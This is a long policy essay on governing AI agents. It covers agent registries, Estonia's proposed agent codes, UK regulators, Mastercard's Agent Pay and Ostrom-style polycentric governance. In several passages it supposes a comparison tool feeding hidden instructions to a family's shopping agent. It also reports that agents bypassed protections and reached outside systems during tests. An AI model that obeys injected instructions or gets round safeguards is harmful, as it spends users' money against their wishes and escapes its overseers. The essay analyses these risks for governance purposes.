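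The article she wrote with Hendrycks and Wu proposes a lighter approach that needs no new legislation or government body and could start with companies adopting existing standards. The two positions can be partly reconciled. A court could order a private registry to reveal an agent's owner, so even people outside the registry would benefit from its records. But a private registry can't make every owner join, and it can't decide that the owner it names must pay. Hadfield leaves the question of who must pay to legislatures, which might make the user or the model's developer strictly liable (without proof of fault), or might eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names. Either approach would need a public record that identifies each agent and who or what backs it.

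Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, tries to attract owners instead of compelling them. His scheme has three tiers:

- **Basic registration** gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- **Standard registration** gives it a defined legal form and gives those behind it legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive. A court could lift the protection, as it can when people abuse a company.
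- **Full registration** adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach expects the records to make an insurance market possible. Insurance would give more owners a reason to register, which would add more records, without a government mandate. This is plausible for owners who want customers' trust. The protections in the middle tier are harder to supply privately, because an owner can agree with a customer to cap the customer's claims but can't make that agreement with strangers its agent may harm. Limiting strangers' claims takes legislation or an existing legal form such as a company. So even voluntary registration might need legislation before it was worth much.

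Limited liability also shifts risk onto the people harmed. If an agent with a $50,000 bond causes losses of $2,000 at each of sixty firms, the claims total $120,000 and the bond covers less than half. For correlated failures like this, the size of the bond matters more than whether the agent is registered. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu raise a similar concern about legal personhood for agents, which owners might use to offload their own liability.

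Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry with a role for government, and they discuss registration as a condition of taking part in the economy. They leave open how the registry and the control plane should be governed. This matters because whoever can change an agent's legal status there can stop its owner's business.

### Using the domain-name system

Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, wants to build on existing infrastructure. She supports a bid by the Agent Community Foundation to run a new domain ending, .agent, much as other organisations run .org and .edu. She discloses that she advises the foundation. Owners could list their public-facing agents under .agent if they accepted requirements on transparency and liability. Dyson would also require liability insurance, because she trusts the judgement of an insurer with money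 at risk more than that of a marketing firm.

ICANN itself would check very little, leaving each registry to vet registrants' identity and activities. An .edu name signals an educational institution because its registry restricts who may have one, whereas anyone can buy an .org name. The value of a .agent name would therefore depend on who wins the right to run the domain and how strictly they enforce the rules. The foundation hoped to win through a process for community bids. If it fails, the domain may go to auction, where Dyson expects commercial bidders such as Vercel, an AI tools provider, and Unstoppable Domains, a crypto company.

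Balazs Nemethi, the foundation's founder, warns that an auction winner would probably control the naming of every agent on the internet. This overstates the risk, because an owner could give its agent an address under .com or use no domain name at all. For the same reason, the foundation's rules would reach only owners who want the name. Dyson expects these to be mainly people who sell agents to individuals and small businesses, since larger customers can rely on contracts and lawyers.

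A domain name also doesn't prove who controls it. An automated check, such as the one Let's Encrypt performs for websites, shows only that somebody controls the name. A .agent registry would have to verify owners separately and keep its information current.

Singapore is exploring the same infrastructure without committing to a national register. Its media and technology regulator is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the domain-name system can identify and verify agents across platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). In parliament on 4 November, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let different parties verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim, including Tin's wish to avoid "walled gardens" in which each platform recognises only its own agents.

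Lau did not promise the registry. The government will work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether it needs common infrastructure of that kind. Meanwhile, parts of the state are building narrower systems. The central bank and financial institutions are developing one that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and the government's technology agency is building an internal register of public bodies' agents and the officers responsible for them. Linking an agent to the person or organisation behind it is much easier for these bodies than it would be for a national registry, because a bank already knows its customers and an agency knows its staff. It would be harder to do this for an agent that acts for a tourist or a foreign company.

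### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has the shared identity system that Singapore is still considering for agents. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced plans to give agents digital identities, so that an agent could act for a person or a company with limited powers. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, an owner might permit an agent only to view data, prepare a document or act within a financial limit. At present, people who want an assistant to do one task may have to give it access to everything.

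The design Ilves described in August is more modest than the headlines about legal rights for bots suggest. A person would receive a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9. A separate register would hold this code and link it to its owner. The code would give the person one machine identity, through which any number of agents could act, each with its own mandate, so the owner could replace an agent without applying for a new code.

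Officials allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft law, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the text in October, as the business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The initial version let both people and companies register several agents each. In a later, narrower version, only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

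The narrowing makes the scheme easier to run but leaves out much of an open ecosystem. In the washing-machine purchase, the family's agent could have a code, but the merchant's agent and the comparison tool couldn't. Even the family's coverage depends on what "one agent" means. If the code belongs to one program, the family's other agents have none. If it covers all the family's software, as in the design Ilves described, a merchant learns that one of the family's programs acted but not which one, and withdrawing the code to stop one faulty agent would cut off the others too. Individual mandates would avoid that, provided that services check them.

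Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and advised ministries to reject it. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, although the State Chancellery had. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told the broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. An agent would also need strong authentication and a way of signing that is as secure as an Estonian ID card. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, he said, overall security could fall.

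Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would not give agents identities, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear of legal personhood but not Ansper's objection. An agent that holds its owner's PIN can still log in as the owner, and the login will look like the owner's. The codes will separate people from machines only if agents can use them securely and owners have a reason to prefer them to sharing a PIN.

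Public services must also be able to read and enforce a mandate. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a €1 million project of Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), is working on this. It separates permission to retrieve information from permission to take an action, and both from a person's approval or signature. One of its principles is that an owner can withdraw permission to prevent further actions under it. The project runs until April 2028, so the register could open well before services have a tested way to act on what it contains.

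The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act, as Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Code for AI*. Parliament must still approve it. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a publicity stunt. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code is meant to distinguish people's actions from those of their agents and ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person.

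### What an entry shows about safety

A register can link an agent to a person, but control comes from mandates and the services that enforce them. Whether an agent's actions are safe depends on how it behaves, and an identifier and an owner's name don't describe its behavior.

Other industries keep registration separate from proof of safety. Hadfield's examples of registration include cars, pesticides and medical devices. Police can trace a car's registered owner from its number plate, but they need an inspection to find out whether the brakes work. Under US regulations, a medical device manufacturer that presents its registration number as a sign of official approval is guilty of misbranding. Hadfield's proposal for advanced AI models would require developers to disclose what they know, but not to pass any test or meet any standard. For agents, she expects legislatures to add rules on training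 and conduct later, with revocation of registration as the penalty. Safety would then come from those rules and from someone's ability to detect breaches.

Accountability can still improve safety indirectly. An owner who expects a claim has a reason to test an agent and cap its spending, and the register makes a claim more likely by identifying a defendant. This works best for failures that one careful owner could have prevented. It would not stop the electricity price cycle, in which no owner is at fault.

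Registration might do harm if people read it as a safety certificate. Suppose the faulty comparison tool feeds hidden instructions to the family's agent. The agent still has a working key, a valid registry entry and an honest owner. A merchant that relaxes its other checks for registered agents would be worse off than one that keeps those checks for every agent.

The list of components in an agent's profile has more direct value for safety. Once somebody finds the fault in the comparison tool, a registry with current lists could identify every registered agent that used the tool and warn the owners within minutes, much as a carmaker uses registration data to recall a model with bad brakes. Owners would have to update the lists whenever an agent connected to a new tool, which the family's agent does in the middle of a purchase. An escrow that opens only through legal process after harm would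 be too slow, so the rules would need an exception that lets the registry's operator search the lists by component before anyone files a claim, and warn owners without revealing their names to anyone else.

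## Regulators and platforms as the central authority

A registry's operator can warn owners about a faulty tool but usually can't make them disconnect from it. A regulator might be able to, if a legislature has granted it the power. A platform is a company, such as a marketplace or a payment network, that agents must go through to reach others. It can enforce the terms that owners accepted when they joined. Regulators and platforms differ in whom they can compel and how quickly.

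### Power from law and power from contract

| | Regulator | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Legislation | Terms that users accept in return for access |
| Reach | Everyone within its remit and territory, willing or not | Users of the service, often in many countries |
| Speed | Usually months, but faster where the law allows emergency orders | Seconds, for one payment or account |
| Information | Firms' reports, complaints and records it can demand | Traffic on its own service, as it happens |
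| Appeal | A court or tribunal | The platform's complaints process, then a court |

In practice, the difference between regulators and platforms can be smaller. A shop can reject a card network's terms, but it may lose most of its customers if it does. Some regulators can also act quickly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can immediately restrict a firm it has authorised, and the firm can challenge the restriction in a tribunal afterwards.

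Appeals against regulators work differently from appeals against platforms. A court reviewing a regulator's order asks whether the regulator had the power to make it and followed a fair procedure, while a court hearing a complaint against a platform starts from the contract the platform wrote. Some laws have narrowed this gap. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes all but the smallest online platforms explain why they have suspended an account and provide a way to complain. These rules cover marketplaces but not card networks.

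Regulators usually get information later than platforms do, but they can get it from more sources. An investigator with legal powers can demand records from the family's bank, the merchant and the developer of the comparison tool, and check them against each other. A platform sees its own part of the transaction immediately but may never see the rest.

### What present rules attach to

Legislators usually give duties to somebody a court can identify. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, gives most of its duties to the provider that develops an AI system and the deployer that uses it. The heaviest of these apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit but not shopping for a washing machine. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

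Two articles of the Act deal with interaction. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from contact with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But each provider does this only for its own product and can't inspect the agents that product interacts with. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and access it needs. It exempts most free and open-source tools from this requirement, and such tools are common in the public directories that agents use.

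Three American states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

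These laws would do little about the comparison tool. California's framework requirement covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A skewed product ranking falls far below that threshold, and the tool's developer doesn't train frontier models.

American consumer law applies to more companies. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads the Federal Trade Commission's position as making companies liable for what their autonomous agents do to consumers, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner wants to go further and make agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. Such a duty would govern how an agent treats its own user, but it would not settle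 what agents that meet this duty may do to each other's users or to third parties.

Competition law comes closest to governing interaction itself, because it prohibits firms from doing some things together that each might lawfully do alone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets UK competition and consumer law implications for businesses*, Britain's competition regulator has specifically raised the risk that interacting agents will collude or exchange information, even if the people behind them never agreed to. The law firm sees this as a sign of where scrutiny is heading, but no court has ruled on the point in the cases it describes. The existing prohibition is narrower than the regulator's concern because it covers agreements and concerted practices between firms. A seller that merely watches a rival's price and responds doesn't normally break it. The German petrol stations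 would therefore be hard to prosecute, because their algorithms raised margins without any way to communicate. In the electricity cycle, the suppliers undercut one another and none of them gains from a common price, so it isn't collusion.

### Four British regulators without a lead body

Four British regulators are dealing with agents together. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial services, the Information Commission enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which describes itself as voluntary. The forum has a chief executive and a joint research team, but it has no legal existence of its own and can't fine anybody or order a company to switch off an agent. Its 2025 *Call for Views* on agents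 stated that any response would count as sent to each of the four regulators.

The regulators first set out a shared position in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper that carries no policy weight. They agreed that existing law already applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce its deployer's responsibility. They also recognised that a network of agents can cause harm even when each agent looks benign, which makes the harm hard to detect and attribute. They suggested new monitoring and detection tools, but didn't make any regulator responsible for watching such networks.

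Their remits overlap even in an ordinary purchase. If the family's agent bought the washing machine on credit, the CMA would deal with a misleading price, the FCA with the loan, and the ICO with a leaked home address. The law firm Ashurst gives a more serious example, in which a payment agent on a streaming service uses personal data to commit fraud. That could involve all four regulators, and Ashurst expects the result to depend on how well they coordinate.

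The CMA and the FCA have also set out what they expect of firms in their own fields. The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, holds a business responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, with fines of up to 10% of turnover. It tells firms to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* adds that the CMA expects people to regularly review an agent's marketing, pricing and handling of refunds.

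The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges loans, makes payments or invests for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A developer's legal position may therefore change when a user asks a general-purpose agent to do something new.

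The CMA's guidance clearly covers the merchant's agent, but it is less clear whether it covers the family's agent. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested". Applying data protection law requires identifying the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that this is much harder when different companies supply an agent's model, tools and data. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026 sets out the regulators' view of how the law applies to personal agents, but courts may disagree.

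On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor and the Minister for AI. Their letter, the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), describes their coordinated work and what they expect from firms that bring these agents to market. It also complains that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). This points to a weakness of having no lead body, because a company can consult the regulator it knows best and leave the others to find out later. Firms have their own reasons to want more coordination, and MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that they have asked for it.

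Overlapping remits also helped in October, when no single regulator was responsible for the safety of agents. The ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems during tests. It could do so because personal data might have been at risk. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these were enquiries and the ICO hadn't found anybody in breach. The ICO also told the government that the way developers train their models strains the limits of data protection law, and it asked for evidence to help it write a statutory code. A regulator with a narrow remit could therefore start asking questions, but it will need others to change the law.

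The British arrangement has gaps that better coordination among its members wouldn't close. Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses electricity suppliers and would be the natural body to deal with the price cycle, but it doesn't belong to the forum. Public services are another gap. Loosemore argues that no senior figure in government has said how those services will deal with citizens' agents, and that waiting will let large technology companies set the terms. The four regulators have so far shown that they can agree on what the law requires within about a year of asking for views, but not that they could respond together to a failure that spreads within hours.

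### How a payment network admits and expels agents

Mastercard's Agent Pay shows how a contract-based authority works. In an ordinary card payment, the merchant's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank (the issuer), which approves or declines it. Many payments already use a token, a substitute number that hides the real card number from the merchant. Agent Pay ties the token to a particular agent.

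1. **Registration.** Mastercard must recognise an agent before it can use these tokens, according to Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement*.
2. **Permission.** The family sets limits on what the agent may buy and spend.
3. **Payment.** The agent presents its token at the checkout, and the issuer decides whether to approve the purchase.
4. **Record.** The token identifies which agent made the purchase, so the family's bank can trace a disputed charge to it.

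PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* lists four problems that the scheme deals with: unverified agents that make fraudulent purchases, technical standards that don't fit together, unclear instructions that lead to disputes, and payments the consumer didn't approve. All four concern a single purchase rather than the combined effect of many valid ones.

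Exclusion can be limited to a single agent. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, a help page from a payments vendor, describes how a cardholder can use a banking app to revoke one agent's tokens while other agents' tokens keep working. Mastercard can also look for patterns across banks, such as an agent whose purchases from one merchant keep being reversed, and flag that agent without making the bank close the cardholder's account. Because an agent must be registered to use the tokens, withdrawing its registration would shut it out of the scheme for all its users.

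This lets the network see many payments but little of what led to them. The issuer sees the amount, the merchant and the agent. The merchant sees the order and that an agent placed it. Mastercard sees payments across many issuers and merchants. None of them sees the comparison tool's rankings or the offers the agent turned down. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce momentum* promises that users will know which agent acted and where it bought the goods, but doesn't promise an explanation of the agent's choices.

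Mastercard has also published an open specification called Verifiable Intent for recording what the consumer authorised. Google, IBM and the payment processor Fiserv have committed to it, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. A Fiserv executive expects it to help merchants in disputes. If the family asked for a washing machine and the agent bought gift cards, the record would show the mismatch.

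The mismatch doesn't settle who pays. Losses follow Mastercard's usual rules for payments by token, according to Eco. The issuer bears a fraud loss if the token was valid and the payment respected the cardholder's limits, and consumers keep their right to have a payment reversed, known as a chargeback. Eco is an outside vendor and its summary is brief, so it is better evidence for the general rule than for unusual cases. Applied to the washing machine, the rule gives these likely results:

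| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief takes over the agent and uses its valid token | The family's bank |
| The merchant takes the money and never delivers | The merchant, after a chargeback |
| Hidden instructions make the agent buy gift cards within its spending limit | Unclear, since the family authorised the agent but not the purchase |
| Skewed rankings lead the agent to a worse machine, which arrives as described | The family |
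| A better merchant loses the sale | That merchant, which has no payment to dispute |

Card rules work well for the first two rows because banks and merchants have long dealt with theft and failed deliveries. The losses in the last two come from interactions between agents and a shared tool, and they stay with people who may never learn that anything went wrong.

### What a marketplace sees

A marketplace operator can see more than a payment network can, and earlier, because it hosts the listings, searches and offers that come before a payment. It could notice thousands of agents switching to one seller within a minute. It can also slow or suspend trading. It admits agents through their owners' accounts, which it can close.

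This depends on agents using accounts or otherwise identifying themselves. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots. Arkose classified 77.4% of the agent sessions it saw as legitimate, but 97.7% of those carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. At those rates, a website that blocked every unidentified agent would turn away about 756 legitimate visits in every 1,000 agent sessions to keep out at most 226 others. Arkose used its own method to classify the sessions, and it benefits if its customers worry about telling good sessions from bad ones. But even if the figures are far off, most agents would still be unidentified.

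An ordinary website often can't tell which agent to exclude. A payment network avoids this problem by requiring a token for each purchase, but ordinary websites have no comparable requirement.

### Compulsion against a working off-switch

The case for a regulator is that it can bind people who never agreed to its rules, and that the public has some control over it. A legislature sets its powers, ministers and courts can check them, and someone who loses a business because of a regulator's decision can ask an independent judge to reverse that decision. The ICO's work with model developers shows how far a regulator can reach. Neely reports that ten of the largest have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. A marketplace could demand such changes only from developers that wanted to sell through it.

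A regulator acts on firms, usually after harm has occurred, so it may be too slow when agents fail together and quickly. It could respond faster by setting rules in advance for software to apply within seconds. For example, it could require every energy supplier to hold a price for a day, or every marketplace to pause when switching passes a set level. Such rules work for failures that somebody has foreseen, but they help much less with new ones, because the regulator must first learn of the failure and then find an existing power that covers it. A regulator also has little power over a volunteer abroad who maintains a free tool.

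A platform's advantage is that it can see traffic as it happens and stop some of it at once, without proving that anybody broke the law. Card networks and banks already decline suspicious payments this way, and a customer who wanted the purchase can confirm it and try again. Wrongly declining one payment does little harm, but an automated decision that wrongly blocks an agent could lose its developer every customer in a day. The platform also has commercial reasons to favour some agents over others.

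Law can answer part of the complaint about accountability through rules on notice and appeal. The CMA can also designate a large technology firm as having strategic market status and then impose requirements on it, including on fairness and the exclusion of rivals. The platform would keep its off-switch, but a public body would limit how the platform used it.

Limited coverage is harder to fix. A card network can stop an agent from paying by card, but the agent can still pay by bank transfer, send messages, publish false reviews or pass bad data to other agents. Its owner can also move it to a rival network. A platform's view of the traffic on its own service is a good reason to let it halt activity there, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for the whole ecosystem, most of which it can't see.

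### Whether either could have stopped the faulty tool

In the washing-machine purchase, the comparison tool's bad update reaches dozens of firms within hours. If the update only skews the rankings, the payment network sees customers paying genuine merchants for machines that arrive. Complaints start days later, after delivery, and a modest shift in orders between merchants looks like ordinary competition, so the network would have no reason to act that afternoon.

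A payment network would have a better chance of catching a malicious tool update if the update told agents to buy gift cards from a particular seller. Agents with different owners would all start making the same odd purchase, and the network might notice within an hour. It could then decline payments to the seller, which would cut off the thief's income. But the token identifies the agent, not the tools it used, so the network wouldn't know where the instructions came from. Meanwhile, the tool would keep sending them to office assistants that never buy anything.

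The company that runs the underlying model might find the source sooner, because many of the affected agents may pass the tool's output to the same model. The company would need permission to search its customers' data for such patterns, and it would miss agents whose owners run a model on their own computers.

A regulator would probably hear about the fault last. The laws on AI described above don't require the tool's developer to report a bad ranking. If personal data leaked, British law would give each affected firm up to 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the ICO. The ICO would then receive separate reports from firms that might not know they used the same tool. It would be well placed to connect the reports, but by then the update would have been in use for days.

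A regulator could have done more before the update than after it. For example, it could have required public directories to send a notice when they withdraw a tool, and businesses to set their agents to disconnect from the tool when the notice arrives. In Britain, the rule would concern consumer protection, cybersecurity and personal data, and it isn't clear which of the four regulators would write it.

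## Polycentric governance and whether its conditions hold for AI agents

Britain's four digital regulators have binding powers and overlapping remits, and none of them leads the others. In the mid-twentieth century, many students of American city government considered such arrangements pathological. A metropolitan area could contain many cities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into one large government, which some called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, objected that nobody should condemn the existing system before studying how it worked.

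They called such an area a polycentric political system, meaning that it has many formally independent centres of decision-making. Whether the centres also act independently has to be checked case by case. To the extent that they compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or take their conflicts to somebody who can settle them, they may behave coherently enough to count as a system.

Water in southern California was one of their examples. Cities that pumped from the same underground basins sued one another in the state courts, and the judgments became much of the region's water policy, but the lawsuits didn't add any water. Los Angeles built an aqueduct on its own and made neighbouring areas give up their separate governments in return for a supply. This caused so much resentment that later projects needed consent. The cities then negotiated through their league and formed a Metropolitan Water District,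 which brought in water from the Colorado River. The region never merged its governments, but it needed courts that could enforce a judgment and a new agency large enough for the task. No single city could control smog, and the counties struggled too, so the state took on a growing role.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that the original article had neglected rules. He took the correction from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who, as far as Ostrom knew, had coined the term. In a polycentric order, many participants act independently but adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Somebody must be able to enforce those rules with sanctions, but no single office has the final monopoly on legitimate force. Ostrom did not assume that such systems were efficient, but he expected them to work well if each authority's size matched that of the problem it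 dealt with, if authorities cooperated where they all stood to gain, and if they had somewhere to resolve their conflicts.

In *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, McGinnis (2015) also cautions against presuming that polycentric governance produces order. His definition keeps the many centres, overlapping responsibilities and shared laws and norms, but drops the orderly result that other writers had included. He describes American health care as fragmented on many dimensions and would call systems like it "proto-polycentric". The definition describes who holds authority, so an agent ecosystem could meet it and still not work.

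### What the word does not mean

In a polycentric system, each centre holds its powers in its own right, so a head office cannot take them back. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define the centres as having limited and autonomous prerogatives under an overarching set of rules. Polycentric governance is easily confused with decentralisation, in which the central authority can reclaim the powers it delegates. For example, a marketplace may let its regional offices decide which agents to admit, but head office can take that decision back.

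Polycentricity is broader than a market or federalism. McGinnis treats a perfectly competitive market as a polycentric system with only one kind of interaction, voluntary exchange. Vincent Ostrom complained that critics had dismissed the 1961 article as a market model, even though economic theory predicts that selling public goods to individual buyers will fail. Federalism usually refers to levels of government, and McGinnis calls polycentricity "federalism on steroids" because it also includes school districts, professional associations, charities and firms.

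By the Ostroms' standard, a polycentric system needs common rules as well as independence, so a lack of government is not enough to make a system polycentric. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) discusses agents that trade and post across the open internet through ad hoc channels, with no shared protocol, norms or way to settle disputes. It does not count these agents as a society, however often they interact. They would not be a polycentric system either, because they lack common rules.

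### Two meanings in the debate about agents

Reid and colleagues define polycentric governance much as the Ostroms did, as several independent authorities operating in one domain. But they use the term for owners who voluntarily adopt shared standards where no central authority exists. An agent takes part by connecting to infrastructure that supports a standard, finding other agents that use it and verifying that they do. An owner who doesn't want to rely on such standards can instead restrict the agent to a few harmless tasks. Unlike a California court or water district, nobody in this arrangement can tax, fine or compel anyone.

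Treating polycentric governance as purely voluntary leads to mistakes on both sides. Supporters who cite southern California as evidence for a voluntary identity standard overlook that its success depended partly on court judgments. Critics are right that owners can't compel strangers to follow a voluntary standard, but a polycentric arrangement could also include the ICO, a court in Singapore and a card network, each of which can compel somebody. The fair comparison is between one designated authority and several authorities, some of them with binding powers.

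A platform can be a central authority for its own users and also one centre in a polycentric system. Mastercard is a central authority for agents that pay with its tokens, as Visa is for agents that use its service. The two companies are separate centres with overlapping customers, but they form a polycentric system only to the extent that they take account of each other, for instance by accepting the same record of what a customer authorised or by telling each other when they expel an agent. Someone can therefore consistently want a strong platform within each market and no single authority above the platforms, though how well competition restrains a platform depends on how easily agents' owners can leave it.

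### Police departments and shared fisheries

Reformers in the 1970s expected large police departments to outperform small ones. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis by comparing small departments with large city forces that served similar neighbourhoods. They used several indicators of performance and found no case in which the large, centralised department did better. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville.

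The team then looked at 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so there was little of the duplication reformers had complained about. The most efficient forces got more out of the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. But areas did better when only a few organisations supplied radio communication and crime laboratories. A small town could run its own patrols and buy laboratory work from a larger producer.

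The same division between local and shared work may suit agents. Handling complaints about washing machines, like police patrolling, benefits from local knowledge, in this case of the merchants. Many organisations could share a public list of withdrawn tools, as police departments can share a laboratory. But the comparison is weaker because the researchers couldn't assign neighbourhoods to departments at random, and because each department had a territory and a tax base, which a standards body for agents lacks.

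Elinor Ostrom also worked on shared resources that people can overuse. In laboratory experiments with Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight participants each divided tokens between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other worked like a fishery, where every extra boat reduces everybody's catch. If the group put in X tokens altogether, each token there earned

23 − 0.25X cents.

Compared with leaving its tokens in the fixed market, the group gains X × (18 − 0.25X) cents. This gain peaks at 324 cents, when the group invests 36 tokens. But each person who adds a token keeps its return and shares the damage with seven others, so self-interested players should keep adding tokens until the total reaches 64, or 8 each. The group's gain then falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

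Participants who couldn't communicate did even worse than that prediction. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- When participants could talk face to face between rounds, joint earnings rose sharply, although nobody could enforce a promise and each person still decided in private.
- When they couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another, they used fines so heavily that the cost outweighed the benefit. Some fines looked like revenge.
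- When they could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines, they earned 90% of the maximum after deducting the fines, the best result in any of the experiments.

A field experiment in Colombia compared discussion with a rule imposed from outside. Villagers in ten communities decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. Five communities could discuss the problem, while the other five got a rule that set the ideal limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round. Those under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. This is evidence against weakly enforced rules, which are common in poor rural areas, but it is much weaker evidence against a card network that checks every payment.

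People can shame one another by talking, but it isn't clear that agents respond in the same way. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a replication by Dante in which five language-model agents reached full efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. Communication also lets a dishonest agent mislead the others. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversary in a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These are small experiments with particular models, but they suggest that agents may need enforceable penalties in situations where promises were enough for people.

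Elinor Ostrom derived her eight design principles from case studies of real commons. Her team screened more than 500 and coded the few with enough detail, including 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. She hoped to identify the specific rules that led to success, but they varied too much, with 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take or do. So she looked for broader features that long-lived arrangements had and failed ones lacked. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of the principles and found that two-thirds supported them. Still, the principles describe what long-lived arrangements had in common, and don't establish that adopting them will make a new arrangement last.

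### Whether an agent ecosystem is a commons

The design principles concern common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people out of and where what one person takes is no longer there for others. An agent ecosystem contains some resources like that, but also other types of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: the capacity of a free public tool server | Public good: a published warning about a faulty tool |
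| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a washing machine | Toll good: a payment network's identity service |

The top left cell includes two important resources, a shop's open service desk and reputation scores. The desk can answer only so many agents at once, so a flood of automated queries crowds out other users. Reputation scores are a less obvious case. Each fake review makes the scores a little less informative, so dishonest users deplete the trust that honest ones built up. The principles apply fairly directly to both.

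They fit the other cells less well. Reading a warning doesn't use it up, so the difficulty is getting somebody to produce one, and studies of police services are a better guide for warnings than studies of fisheries. The electricity price cycle isn't overuse of a resource either.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a governed commons from open access, where anybody can take what they like. It applies the design principles to resources that a community can pool, such as training data, model weights or computing power. Such a community can say what it owns and who belongs to it, but the family, the merchant and the tool's developer own nothing jointly and may never deal with one another again. Fishers who ruin a fishery lose their living, whereas the author of a malicious update can take the money and disappear. The design principles can help with people who have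 a stake in the ecosystem, but somebody else has to deal with people who have none.

### The design principles one by one

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that people overused a shared resource, much as pessimistic theorists had predicted, when they didn't know one another and couldn't communicate effectively, and so couldn't develop agreements or sanctions. Strangers' agents on the open web start out close to that position. Whether the design principles can help therefore depends on whether somebody can give these agents ways to know one another, communicate, and develop agreements and sanctions.

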